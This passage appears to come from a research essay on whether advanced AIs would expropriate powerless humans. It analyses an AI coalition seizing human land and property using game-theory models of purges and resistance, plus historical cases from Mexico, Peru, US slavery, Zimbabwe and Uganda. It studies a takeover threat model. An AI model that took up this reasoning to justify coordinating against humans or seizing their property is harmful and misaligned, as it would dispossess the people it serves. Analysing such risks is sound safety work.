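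A rise in risk from 5 to 10 percent can still make a deal not worth taking. Suppose a deal gains an AI 10 units if its partner is honest and loses it 100 if the partner is the kind that would rob anyone. At a 5 percent risk, the deal is worth 4.5 units on average. At 10 percent, it loses 1 unit on average, so the AI should turn it down or ask for security. If the AI could lose at most 50 units, the deal would still be worth 4 units on average at the higher risk. An AI that had robbed humans would therefore keep much of its ordinary business but lose some deals that require a lot of trust.

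It would also have to compete with AIs that could have robbed humans and didn't. If every AI willing to rob humans does so at the first chance, those that hold back must be among the 50 percent that would rob no one. Other AIs could trust them completely, and would prefer them to a partner that carries a 10 percent risk. Less honest AIs might notice this and leave humans alone to look trustworthy. Sparing humans would then be weaker evidence of good character, but the humans would keep their property.

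### Ants, ice cream and pigs

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to care as little about the robbery of humans as people care about the robbery of animals. Human societies legally protect animals only where it suits human values and tastes, as with pets and some ecosystems, and they recognized no property rights for the dodo. In the interview with Assadi, Filan suggests that the gap between AIs and humans may be less like the gap between clever and stupid people than the gap between people and tigers, which people cage and whose land they take.

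Assadi answers, following Katja Grace, that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. If ants could understand an offer, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Assadi would even give mosquitoes artificial blood in exchange for not biting. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so they don't face this barrier to trade.

People can't communicate with ants, which explains why nobody hires them, but humans in this future aren't looking for work. Communication makes it possible to include someone in a property system, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that Hume's creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position because they are rational. They could presumably understand an offer too, but Hume still leaves them without property because the stronger side has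 nothing to fear from them.

Filan also doubts that advanced AIs would find humans much better at communicating than we find ants. They might see humans as having only got as far as the joint-stock company and being unable to understand whatever came after it. Most of the work worth doing might be too complicated to explain to humans.

Assadi replies that people already trade across gaps like this. A man who sells ice cream on a beach almost certainly doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, its software or its ways of measuring productivity, and might not even after ten years of lessons. Yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. He can do business at the level he understands, while Amazon uses more sophisticated arrangements elsewhere. Assadi adds that this requires both sides to have started out in the same property system. When more sophisticated groups gained by robbing less sophisticated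 ones, they had often met as military opponents with no shared legal system.

The ice cream seller is good evidence that a large gap in ability isn't enough to make the stronger side steal, but he is weak evidence about what a coalition of all the strongest agents would do. If Amazon sent people to take his cart, he could call the police, who don't work for Amazon. AIs that could openly seize human property would be stronger than any police force that tried to stop them. They would also have much more to gain than Amazon would from taking one man's ice cream, because humans might own a tenth of the world.

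Filan then turns to killing. A pig knows nothing about shares or contracts, but it arguably understands, in some sense, that it doesn't want to be killed. People kill pigs anyway. If they reasoned as Assadi expects AIs to reason, they would spare pigs for fear that AIs would otherwise kill humans.

Assadi first replies that pigs don't reciprocate. Animals kill other animals all the time, and wild hogs, cattle and horses sometimes kill people. Chickens don't, but Assadi thinks they would if they were the size of dinosaurs. Assadi would not be at all optimistic about humans either if they were carrying out terrorist attacks on AIs. Filan objects that, in the precedent argument, the strong spare the weak because they worry about how someone even stronger will treat them, so it shouldn't matter whether the pig is peaceful.

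Assadi's reply could be defended by supposing that AIs follow a rule that protects anyone who keeps to it. Eating pork doesn't break this rule, because pigs don't keep to it, but robbing a law-abiding human does. Weaker AIs would then have good reason to be alarmed when an AI robs humans, but no reason to be alarmed by a pig farm. However, AIs could get the same security from a rule that protects only law-abiding *AIs*. Assadi thinks many people might be vegetarians if animals were never violent, but admits to having no idea what people would really do.

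Assadi also points out that people have a special reason to kill pigs, since almost nothing else in the universe is as good to eat. AIs would have no comparable use for human bodies, but human land and power stations would still be useful to them.

Assadi's last reply is that most people have never considered that AIs might one day treat humans as humans treat animals, so they couldn't have taken it into account. AIs, however, will know that more capable AIs are coming. Assadi wonders whether this is a reason to go back to being vegetarian.

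People who work on AI risk do have this foresight, so their diets are a rough test of the reply. Filan's impression is that they are more likely than the general public to be vegetarian, but that most aren't. This is weak evidence against Assadi, because one person's diet has almost no effect on how AIs will behave, and it isn't clear that AIs would copy people's treatment of pigs. AIs that robbed humans would have more to worry about, since the AIs watching them would include their own trading partners and future rivals. But if there were millions of AIs, each might also think its own choice would have little effect on what the others did.

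## Can a coalition throw out its weakest members and then stop?

The outgroup reply works only if AIs would rob humans and then stop. If robbing one group usually led to robbing another, weaker AIs would have good reason to defend humans, even if they had a low opinion of them. Political economists have studied this problem among kings, juntas and dictators, who also need allies and are often tempted to turn on them later. Two of their models are closely relevant to the dispute, but both are about people, so applying them to AIs means deciding which actors in the models correspond to AIs and which to humans.

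### A ruler and two groups of citizens

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) argues that rulers respect rights when doing so is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would resist together. His model has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler moves first and can rob both groups, one or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist, and the robbery fails only if both do. A ruler who robs one group can share the loot with the other.

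Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assigned payoffs to this game for a laboratory experiment. A robbed group loses 6 units, of which the ruler gets 3 and the other 3 are wasted. When the ruler robs only one group, the ruler keeps 2 of those 3 units and gives 1 to the other group. A group that resists loses 1 unit, whether or not the resistance works. The table shows each player's gain or loss compared with a year in which nobody robs anyone.

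| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler robs both, neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Ruler robs both, both resist | robbery fails | −1 | −1 |
| Ruler robs A and pays B, neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Ruler robs A and pays B, only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Ruler robs A and pays B, both resist | robbery fails | −1 | −1 |

If they play only once, B has no reason to defend A, because it gains 1 by doing nothing and loses 1 by helping to stop the robbery. A can work this out and sees no point in resisting alone, so the robbery succeeds. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

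B may think differently if the same players meet every year. Weingast describes a second equilibrium in which each group resists every robbery, even of the other group, as long as the other does the same. If either group ever stands by, both stop resisting for good and the ruler robs both of them every year. If B stood by while the ruler robbed A, it would be 2 units better off this year but 6 units worse off in every later year. If each year counts for a quarter as much as the one before, those later losses add up to exactly 2. If B gives later years more weight than that, it should defend A. The ruler then expects both groups to resist and robs neither.

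However, repetition doesn't guarantee this result. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler could also rob A every year and pay B, whatever has happened before. In this equilibrium, the two groups would fight back only if the ruler robbed both at once. B gets an extra 1 unit a year, so it is better off than if the ruler robbed nobody. This is very close to what the outgroup reply predicts, since one group permanently lacks the law's protection while the other lives comfortably under it.

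But B is safe only as long as everyone expects the ruler to rob A. The ruler would gain just as much by robbing B and paying A, and neither group would resist that either. B gains 1 in a year when it shares the loot and loses 6 in a year when it is robbed, so it should prefer a ruler who robs nobody if it expects to be robbed more than one year in seven.

### What decides between the two outcomes

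Both outcomes are stable, so which one a society ends up with depends not only on the payoffs but also on what each group expects the other to do. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, suggests that ideas of justice can act as focal points in games like this, even among selfish players. If everyone can tell which outcome is fair, they can use it to predict what the others will do.

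Weingast applies the model to England before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II attacked the political rights of the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. James II then turned on the Tories, and the two parties joined forces to replace him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things no king could do, which made it easier for both parties to recognise the next violation. The Tories had been in B's position and accepted a general rule only after a king had attacked them too.

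*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, a 2025 paper about legal limits on algorithms, draws on Weingast's later work for the point that a constitution binds only when citizens are willing and able to act together against violations. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2013) applies similar reasoning to officials. A government that wants to violate people's rights needs administrators to do it, and laws that everyone knows about shape what each administrator expects the others to do. AIs running courts and land registers would be in this position if someone ordered them to strike out every human owner. A well-known law protecting all owners would help them refuse together, whereas an equally well-known law that protected only AI owners would make it easier for them to coordinate on complying.

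In the laboratory, people often fail to protect each other. Cason and Mui ran repeated versions of the game with 378 people, mostly students, playing for money. Leaders soon learned to rob one player and pay off the other, which they did in more than 95 percent of robberies after the first ten rounds. Repeated play with the same partners made robbery less common than in a game with new partners each round, but leaders still tried it at least half the time.

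One reason is that leaders can use repetition too. In Cason and Mui's eight-round games, leaders who kept robbing often targeted players who had refused to go along. In nine such games, only the player who stood to share the loot resisted the first robbery, and in eight of them the leader made that player the next victim. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted, players who stood to share the loot were significantly more likely to defend the victim. By the same logic, an AI would find it safer to oppose a seizure of human property if the leaders couldn't tell which AIs had opposed them.

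Resistance could succeed even when leaders were able to retaliate. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader began by robbing one player but stopped by the end, and in 26 of these the player sharing the loot had resisted. Private messages between the players also helped. In an earlier experiment without repeated play, Cason and Mui found that letting players communicate raised the share of rounds with no robbery from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), they found the same rates of robbery and resistance when each player was a group making decisions together.

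These results probably overstate how well the mechanism would work among AIs that care only about their own property. In a game played only once, a purely selfish player has no reason to defend a stranger, whatever anyone has promised. Cason and Mui explain the effect of communication by supposing that some people dislike seeing others robbed and will pay to stop it. The precedent argument is supposed to hold even for AIs without such feelings.

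### Putting humans in the place of the victims

Weingast's game can be extended to the AI dispute by treating the strongest AIs as the ruler, humans as group A and weaker AIs as group B. But in the original game, B defends A because it needs A's help to stop the ruler. Weaker AIs would not have that reason to defend powerless humans, who could not help them.

If weaker AIs can stop the strongest AIs by themselves, they can protect their own property without human help, and may as well accept a share of what is seized from humans. If they can't, adding powerless humans to their side wouldn't save them. Either way, they gain nothing from the alliance with humans that Weingast's equilibrium depends on.

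Suppose humans could still wreck enough power stations and data centres to turn a narrow defeat for the weaker AIs into a victory. The weaker AIs would then have a selfish reason to keep humans as allies, and could lose those allies if they let someone seize human property. This is a reason to protect humans whose labour is no longer useful, but only while those humans can still do serious damage.

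Powerless humans could still benefit from an alliance among AIs. If two groups of weaker AIs needed each other, each might watch how the other responded to a robbery of humans. A group that stood by could lose its partner's trust, and with it its means of defence. But this would protect humans only if the two groups treated defending them as a test of loyalty, and the payoffs don't force the groups to choose that test over defending other AIs.

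### Coalitions that turn on their own members

Weingast's model has one ruler who stays in charge. A group of powerful AIs might have no ruler, and any majority of them could turn on the rest. The economist Gordon Tullock thought that juntas, small groups of officers who rule together, face the same danger and tend to shrink to one man as members plot against each other. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled such purges in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), and in many cases the group in their model stops shrinking before only one member is left.

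Each agent in the model has a certain amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else. The expelled agents lose everything and never return, while the survivors divide the income in proportion to their power. No one can make a binding promise not to join a later purge.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both able and willing to throw out the other members. A group is able to do so if it has more than half of the coalition's power. It is willing only if it would itself be self-enforcing, because its members won't join a purge that will end with some of them being thrown out too. Whether a coalition is self-enforcing therefore depends only on the smaller groups within it, so the definition can be applied first to a single agent and then to progressively larger coalitions.

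A single agent is self-enforcing because it has nobody to expel. Two agents with unequal power are not, because the stronger one has a majority of the power and can expel the other. Three agents with powers of 5, 4 and 2 have a total of 11, so none has a majority alone but any two together do.

| Possible purge | What would follow | Who refuses to join |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 expel 2 | 5 expels 4 | 4 |
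| 5 and 2 expel 4 | 5 expels 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 expel 5 | 4 expels 2 | 2 |

Every purge would lead to another, and in each case some agent foresees this and refuses to take part. The agent with power 4 protects the weakest one out of self-interest, because together they can hold off the agent with power 5. If humans were the weakest agent and two AIs were the others, the precedent argument would work without any appeal to law or sympathy.

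The result changes when the survivors of a purge form a self-enforcing coalition. Three AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5 form one, as before, because if two of them expelled the third, the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker. If the coalition also includes a human with power 0, the AIs can rob the human and stop, because expelling the human doesn't change the balance among them. Acemoglu and colleagues allow only positive amounts of power, but a human with a power of 0.1 would fare no better.

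This holds for any group of AIs, because adding or removing a powerless member never changes who has a majority. If the AIs would be stable without the human, they can safely throw the human out. If not, one of them is already in danger, and keeping the human won't protect it. Requiring a larger majority wouldn't protect the human, because the AIs together have 100 percent of the power, which is enough even if a purge needs 99 percent.

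A human group with moderate power could do surprisingly well. If it has a power of 2 instead of 0, alongside the same three AIs, the AIs with 3 and 4 have a better option than siding with the AI with 5. They can join the humans to form a coalition with 9 of the 14 units of power, which is enough to expel the strongest AI, and this coalition is self-enforcing. The humans are attractive partners because they are strong enough to keep the balance but would claim a smaller share of the income than the strongest AI.

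This works only while human power is greater than 1, the difference between the two weaker AIs. If humans had a power of 0.5, they could no longer stop the AI with power 4 from later throwing out the AI with power 3. The AI with power 3 would then prefer to keep all three AIs together, and the humans would be thrown out. If the AIs grew ten times as powerful while human power stayed at 2, the difference between the two weaker AIs would be 10, and human power would be far too small. A small human force might still matter if rival AIs were almost perfectly matched, much as a tiny party can decide who governs in a hung parliament.

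In this model, a coalition may throw out its strongest members rather than its weakest. When agents have nearly but not exactly equal power, a coalition can be stable with 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, each number being one more than double the last. A coalition of ten such AIs would shrink to seven by expelling the three strongest, because the survivors get larger shares when those they expel had the most power. AIs that expected to live in such a world would have far more to fear from each other than from any precedent set by seizing human property.

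### What the models leave out

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues assumes part of what the outgroup reply needs to prove. Its agents already expect each other to carry out a purge whenever they would gain from it, and only the balance of power holds them back. Robbing a human can't weaken their trust in each other, because they have none. But the precedent argument is about AIs that start out trusting a property system and might lose that trust. The model shows that expelling a powerless member leaves the balance of power intact, but not that other reasons for respecting property would survive.

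The model also doesn't represent human rentiers well. Members divide the income according to power, so a powerless member would receive nothing even before a purge, and a rich but powerless human's property has to be added as a separate assumption. If the three AIs together own 12 units and the human owns 1.2, for example, taking the human's property would make each AI 10 percent richer. In the model this is pure gain, since nobody works or invests less after a purge. In Weingast's game, half of what the ruler seizes disappears, but the groups that keep their property don't become less productive. In both models, an AI could ignore the economic damage that Assadi expects. It could also ignore the added risk of losing everything, although a small increase in that risk would be enough to cancel the gain.

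The model of purges also leaves out reputation. In practice, leaders have to persuade people to support them, and those people will want to know how earlier supporters were treated. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies a leader who is tempted to stop paying supporters once rivals are beaten. A leader can recruit more support by letting followers meet in a court or council that could depose the leader for cheating any of them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list such dangers, including palace coups and the collapse of a support coalition, among the internal threats to dictators.

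Such a council would help AIs trust one another after a seizure, which supports the outgroup reply. Its members could punish anyone who cheated another member, but they would have no reason to give humans a seat. Reputation would support the precedent argument only if AIs judged a leader by how it treated outsiders as well as supporters.

Both models also assume that everyone knows who belongs to which group. This matters because a coalition formed to divide loot has a reason to stay small. In *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together*, James Fearon (1999) argues that such coalitions favour ethnicity over party or belief as a criterion for membership because people can't easily change it. If losers could join the winners by switching parties, the winning side would grow until there was little left for each member. AIs might use being a biological human as a criterion for exclusion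 for the same reason. But if some owners were hard to classify, AIs would have to argue about whom to exclude, and any AI that might be excluded would have a reason to object.

### When bystanders don't know who is next

The models leave out another kind of doubt, about how far the robbers mean to go. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, describe an attacker who privately knows how much it would gain from each of two possible victims. It attacks the more tempting one first, and the second victim has to guess whether it will be next. If the second victim knew it would be, it would join the fight, because the two victims do better by fighting together than by giving in. It stays out only if the attack looks specific to the first victim, who then surrenders.

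The second victim's guess depends on how much an attack costs. Suppose the attacker's gain from the first victim is between 0 and 1, its gain from the second is no larger, and all such combinations are equally likely. If each attack costs *c*, the chance that an attacker who has gone after the first victim would also gain from attacking the second is

(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

This chance is 67 percent when *c* is 0.2 but only 25 percent when *c* is 0.6. Suppose that joining the fight would use up a fifth of what the second victim stood to lose and still leave it with a 30 percent chance of defeat. It should then join if its chance of being next is above 50 percent, so it would fight when *c* is 0.2 and stay out when *c* is 0.6.

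Che and colleagues count damage to an attacker's reputation and the breaking of accepted norms among the disadvantages of attacking. A strong taboo therefore makes attacks rarer, but when one happens, bystanders are more likely to think the attacker had a special reason. This is a problem for the precedent argument, because if AIs strongly respected property, robbing humans would be shocking, and other AIs might conclude that humans were a special case.

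Che and colleagues give both attacks the same cost, so the model has to be changed to apply to powerless humans. Robbing humans might cost strong AIs almost nothing, while robbing other AIs would cost them a lot. If attacking an AI still costs 0.6 but robbing humans costs nothing, every attacker would take human property, whatever it thought of AI property. Other AIs would therefore learn nothing from the robbery and would still think there was a 16 percent chance of being next. When both attacks cost 0.6, the same robbery raises their estimate from 16 to 25 percent.

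In this version, robbing humans alarms everyone else less because humans are weak. An AI that robs a well-defended owner shows that it will accept heavy losses to get property, but taking land from someone who can't fight back doesn't show much. Also, the bystander in Che and colleagues' work joins the fight because the first victim's help improves its chances, and powerless humans can't offer that help.

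### Punishing those who stand by

Humans who are no use as allies could still be safe if AIs punished one another for failing to defend them. Imagine 21 AIs of equal power that each earn 10 units a year from their property, and humans who earn 2.1 units from theirs. The AIs follow a rule that anyone who robs an owner or refuses to help stop a robbery loses the protection of the law. Helping costs an AI 0.5 units each time.

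If one AI takes the human property, it gains 2.1 units a year but becomes an outlaw, and the other 20 can take the 10 units a year it was earning before. If another AI stays out of the fight to save 0.5 units, it becomes an outlaw too, and 19 AIs remain to punish it. The humans don't have to do anything. Each AI defends them because it fears the others would punish it if it didn't, and the others would do so because they fear being punished themselves.

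Like the rule about repairing AIs that break down, this rule would be just as stable if it protected only AIs. The narrower rule could even include punishment for AIs that defend humans, much as leaders in the laboratory targeted players who defended victims.

The folk theorem in game theory says, roughly, that if players interact repeatedly and are patient enough, almost any outcome can be stable as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it. Powerless humans, unlike strong AIs, could be forced down to nothing, so an outcome that leaves humans with all their property and one that leaves them with almost none can both be stable. Which one lasts depends partly on how hard it would be to change the rule that AIs already follow.

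Eleven of the 21 AIs would be a majority and could break the rule without fear of the rest. But they wouldn't have much reason to settle for human property, which would give each of them about 0.2 units a year, when they could gain about 9 units each by robbing the other ten AIs. If AIs found it easy to form a bare majority against the rest, humans would be a minor worry for them. They would want a rule strong enough to prevent such majorities from forming, and a promise to defend every owner might be part of that rule.

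A seizure aimed only at humans has a different advantage because all 21 AIs can take part. Each would gain just 0.1 units a year, or 1 percent of its income, but no AI would lose property. Only an AI that feared what would come afterwards would have a reason to object, whereas if eleven AIs plotted against the other ten, any AI that expected to be among the ten would have a strong reason to expose the plot.

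The threat of punishment is also much less convincing against all 21 AIs than against one. The AIs gain by punishing a lone robber, because they can take its property. If they all rob humans together, only they are left to punish the robbery. They could do as Weingast's groups do and permanently stop defending each other's property, but each would then be risking 10 units a year over a robbery that had made it slightly richer. They would all do better to agree that humans had never counted as members and keep defending each other's property. The threat to let the whole system collapse protects humans only if the AIs couldn't reach that agreement or couldn't rely on each other to keep it.

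## What happened when governments seized the property of one group only?

The models show that a coalition could rob one group and stop, but they don't show how often real coalitions have done so. Governments have tried to do this. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that Latin American governments expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares of land between 1930 and 2008, an area about the size of Peru.

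If the precedent argument is right, seizures like these should have spread to new groups or frightened other owners, whereas if the outgroup reply is right, other owners should have kept their property and gone on investing. But seizures often happen alongside wars and government bankruptcies, which also frighten owners, so it is easy to blame a seizure for damage that the war or bankruptcy caused.

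### Selective protection in Mexico

Porfirio Díaz dominated Mexico from 1876 to 1911. The country had weak courts and a record of unpaid foreign loans, yet investment and industry grew. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer, 2003) offers an explanation. A government strong enough to enforce property rights is also strong enough to violate them, so investors need some reason to trust it. But an investor mainly wants his own property to be safe. Díaz could therefore attract investment by protecting only a select group of owners.

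These owners could trust Díaz because powerful people would lose money if he robbed them. *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (Wasserman, 2005), a review of three books on the period, describes how this worked in banking. The government couldn't easily borrow abroad and collected little tax, so it gave one bank, Banamex, valuable privileges in return for credit. From 1897, each state governor could also award one bank charter, which went to his political allies. If Díaz had robbed the banks, the men best placed to rebel against him would have lost money. Haber and colleagues conclude that selective protection needs neither the rule of law nor a stable government, as long as investors can credibly threaten to retaliate.

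This supports the outgroup reply, since insiders invested even though they could see that outsiders had no such protection. But political connections set the insiders apart, rather than a visible trait that outsiders could never acquire. Maurer estimates that the restrictions on banking cost Mexico 1.6 percent of national output in each year of Díaz's rule. Most of this loss came from monopoly, because the privileged banks limited lending and well-connected firms grew faster than better ones. AIs that excluded only humans could still compete freely with each other, so they might avoid this loss.

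The revolution that began in 1910 removed the men who had protected the insiders. During the civil war, the winning side, led by Venustiano Carranza, closed two-thirds of the banks, printed worthless money and took the gold and silver reserves of several important banks. Yet Mexican banking grew rapidly in the 1920s, and some of the old bankers came back, which suggests that the seizure had not destroyed trust for good. The new governments needed credit as badly as Díaz had, so they let the bankers write the rules and founded a national bank that lent money to leading politicians. Domestic bankers expanded their business even though they could see that the government had stopped paying its foreign creditors.

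After the Mexican Revolution, landowners paid generals to protect their estates. But the generals had lost much of their power by the time Lázaro Cárdenas became president in 1934, and the government began to redistribute land on a large scale. Humans could try the same strategy by sharing their income with powerful AIs in return for protection. A general might prefer a regular payment to the trouble of running an estate, but an AI that was already running the estate would have less reason to settle for a share.

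Wasserman praises the research but complains that Haber and colleagues often say what politicians and investors knew or wanted without citing a letter or memorandum. The seizures and the recovery are well documented, but the claim that insiders felt safe *because* powerful men would retaliate is partly an inference from the insiders' behavior.

### Dictators who robbed the old elite

A seizure can even make a ruler's supporters trust him more. *If You're Against Them You're With Us* (Albertus and Menaldo 2012) studies how expropriation affects the survival of autocrats. A new dictator usually owes his position to a small group, such as the officers who staged the coup. Its members worry that he will drop them and make a deal with the rich families who were powerful before, and he gives up that option by seizing those families' property.

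Their appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, models this as a game. Suppose, for example, that the old elite owns 100 units of wealth. A ruler who seizes all of it keeps 40 and gives the officers 60, but loses the elite's support. That support is worth 10 to a loyal ruler, who meant to rely on the officers anyway, and 25 to a disloyal one. A ruler who leaves the elite alone can still extract 40 units from it. A loyal ruler would share this equally with the officers, while a disloyal one would keep it all.

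The officers can't tell whether their ruler is loyal. If he spares the elite, they assume he is disloyal and stage a coup, which has a 50 percent chance of success. A loyal ruler can therefore expect 30 units if he robs the elite and only 10 if he doesn't, while a disloyal ruler can expect 15 if he robs them and 20 if he doesn't. Only loyal rulers rob the elite, so the officers are right to trust a ruler who does.

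Seizing one group's property can reassure a ruler's supporters, which is the opposite of what the precedent argument would suggest, but only if the victims could have been useful allies. The reasoning in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (Albertus, 2015) implies that a dictator who robs only ordinary people reassures nobody, because he may be keeping the elite as possible allies. Humans without power would be in the same position as those ordinary people. An AI couldn't prove its loyalty to other AIs by seizing human property, because an alliance with those humans would have been worth nothing to it anyway.

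Albertus lists the Latin American autocrats who seized land, natural resource companies or banks on a large scale between 1935 and 2008. Their median time in power was 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all autocrats in the region. This gap doesn't measure how much expropriation helped them, because a leader who falls after three months has no time to carry out a land reform, and a leader with firm control of the army may find it easier both to seize property and to stay in office. Six of the 31 periods of rule on the list were those of Mexican presidents, who served fixed six-year terms. Without them, the median falls to 4 years.

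Dictators may also benefit from seizures by making the people who receive the property depend on them. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, a study of Mexican states from 1917 to 1992, finds that the government distributed more land in election years. Peasants received communal land under restrictive rules, and the study argues that this inefficient system kept them dependent on the ruling party. They gained from the seizure of the great estates but did not become secure owners. Weaker AIs offered a share of human property might likewise receive it on terms that keep them dependent.

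In Peru, a seizure aimed at a few owners spread to others. Between 1968 and 1980, two military rulers, Juan Velasco and Francisco Morales Bermúdez, took about 15,000 properties, or 45 percent of the country's farmland. The richest 1 percent of landowners had held 80 percent of private land, and the generals wanted to end their influence over the army. To keep landowners from uniting, the government set a maximum size for estates, which divided owners above the limit from those below it. It later lowered the limit and took land from owners who had been safe under the first rule.

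These smaller landowners had good reason to fear the precedent, but Peru's rule was unusually easy to extend. A government can keep lowering a limit on hectares, but a rule that applies only to "biological humans" has no obvious next step. Albertus also checked whether heavy seizures in one part of Peru led to more seizures there later. In the main analysis they made no difference. A second method showed a small increase, but it disappeared when the analysis included all the competing explanations. The same government directed the whole programme, so these results are weak evidence about whether one coalition's success would encourage another.

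### Slavery and white property

Slavery in the United States is one of the strongest cases for the outgroup reply. By 1860, slaveholders held nearly 4 million people in slavery, and took their labour and almost everything they produced. White owners nevertheless had firm property rights, and courts treated the people they enslaved as part of that property. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. It also ruled that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories, partly because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law.

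The law let white Americans rob Black people, and there is little sign that this made white Americans stop buying land or building factories. Banks accepted enslaved people as security for loans, so the robbery was part of the financial system that white owners relied on. This lasted for about two centuries, and if the precedent had endangered white owners' own property, the danger would probably have become visible in that time.

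White people outside the South eventually came to see slavery as a threat to themselves. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens of free states to help catch people who had escaped, and many Northerners concluded that slaveholders would override anyone's rights to protect their own interests. The Civil War killed at least 620,000 soldiers, and slaveholders, who had robbed others, lost property worth around $3 billion without compensation. But moral opposition to slavery contributed a lot to this outcome, and about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union. Humans would have neither kind of help if they were powerless and the AIs didn't care about them.

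Slaveholders also had to keep forcing people to work, which required patrols, passes and laws against escape for as long as slavery lasted. These controls repeatedly caused conflicts with outsiders. AIs that wanted only land and shares could take them once and would not need to control the former owners afterward, so other AIs would have fewer occasions to be drawn into the conflict.

### Zimbabwe and Uganda

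Starting in 2000, supporters of Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, occupied white-owned farms, and the government then took legal control of them. White people made up less than 1 percent of the population but owned most of the large commercial farms. About 4,000 farmers lost land. In 2005, a constitutional amendment transferred the farms listed for seizure to the state and stopped their owners from challenging the seizure in court.

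Several things caused the economy to shrink by roughly 40 percent between the late 1990s and 2008. Many new farmers had little equipment or experience of running a large farm. They also had no title they could sell, so banks were reluctant to lend to them. Outside farming, the government had already sent troops to fight in Congo and made large unfunded payments to war veterans. Foreign direct investment fell from about $440 million in 1998 to about $60 million in 1999, before the farm occupations began. Investors may have been reacting partly to the government's 1997 list of nearly 1,500 farms to be seized, but the currency had crashed in the same month.

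Zimbabwe's tobacco harvests help to separate the effects of losing skill from those of losing secure title. The country produced about 237 million kilograms in 2000 and about 48 million in 2008. By 2023 the crop had reached a record of nearly 300 million, much of it grown by Black smallholders who still had no freehold title. Merchants supplied them with seed and fertiliser in return for the crop, so the farmers didn't need to mortgage their land. A good deal of the collapse therefore seems to have come from losing experienced farmers and their sources of credit, both of which AIs would keep if they took farms they were already running.

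After seizing white farmers' land, Zimbabwe's government went after other people's property too. In 2005, police demolished homes and market stalls in the cities, and the United Nations estimated that 700,000 people lost their homes, their livelihoods or both. Most were Black. In 2008, a new law required foreign-owned companies above a certain size to transfer 51 percent of their shares to Black Zimbabweans. But the government was short of money and fighting to stay in power, so it might have targeted these groups even if it had left the farms alone.

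In August 1972, Uganda's president, Idi Amin, gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. There were at least 50,000 of them, about half a percent of the population, and they owned much of the country's trade and industry. Amin first said that those with Ugandan citizenship could stay, but officials rejected many people's papers. The government took over more than 5,000 businesses, farms and estates, and gave many to soldiers and other supporters. Annual sugar production fell from well over 100,000 tonnes to a few thousand by the early 1980s.

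New shopkeepers often didn't know how to order stock, and the sugar estates had lost their managers. These losses of skill would have occurred even if the remaining owners had felt safe. But those owners had good reason to be afraid. Within months, Amin also took over British-owned companies, and his soldiers robbed and killed Africans throughout his rule. It is hard to say how much of this followed from the expulsion, because Amin had seized power in a coup and was violent from the start. The government returned many properties in the 1980s and 1990s, and some Asian families came back to invest, so the expulsion did not permanently deter everyone it had targeted.

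Amin's choice of whom to reward was fairly typical. *Economic Nationalism In Latin America and Africa in The Twentieth Century* finds that Latin American governments often seized property to help the lower and middle classes, while African governments tended to favour members of the domestic elite. Some African governments also took the businesses of foreign merchants and passed them to local ones, which did not happen in Latin America. The business historians Decker and Bucheli treat political alliances as central to when and why governments take foreign property. A local merchant who expects to receive a competitor's shop stands to gain from the seizure, though it is also a sign that the government could take his own.

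Foreign investors respond to the risk of seizure, but they don't always stay away. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, notes that governments are more likely to expropriate mines and oil wells than other businesses, yet in countries that expropriate often, an unusually large share of foreign investment goes into natural resources. Hajzler's explanation is that these governments sell mineral rights cheaply to compensate investors for the risk.

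To see how large the discount might be, suppose an investor wants a return of 10 percent a year from a safe mine. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the government will take everything, the mine has to return about 16 percent in the years when it doesn't. AIs worried about a precedent might likewise keep trading but at higher prices, without any general collapse. Higher prices would still hurt the AIs that carried out the seizure if they bought a lot from others, and how much would depend on whether the others thought the danger applied to them.

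There is also some evidence that citizens' civil and political rights, especially workers' rights, tend to decline after their government expropriates foreign assets. The loss of foreign investment seems to be part of the reason. However, a lasting decline in citizens' rights is different from the seizure of their property.

### Enemy property in the First World War

States at war can clearly mark an outgroup by nationality, which is written in people's papers. Before 1914, lawyers generally held that a state should not seize enemy civilians' private property. Most of the major powers abandoned this rule during the First World War. In December 1918, for example, the American government auctioned off the US business of Bayer, the German company that made aspirin, for $5.3 million. The Treaty of Versailles then allowed the Allies to keep German private property in their territories and left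 Germany to compensate the owners. The historian Nicholas Mulder has written about how far this departed from earlier practice, and Daniela Caglioti has traced such measures across the countries at war.

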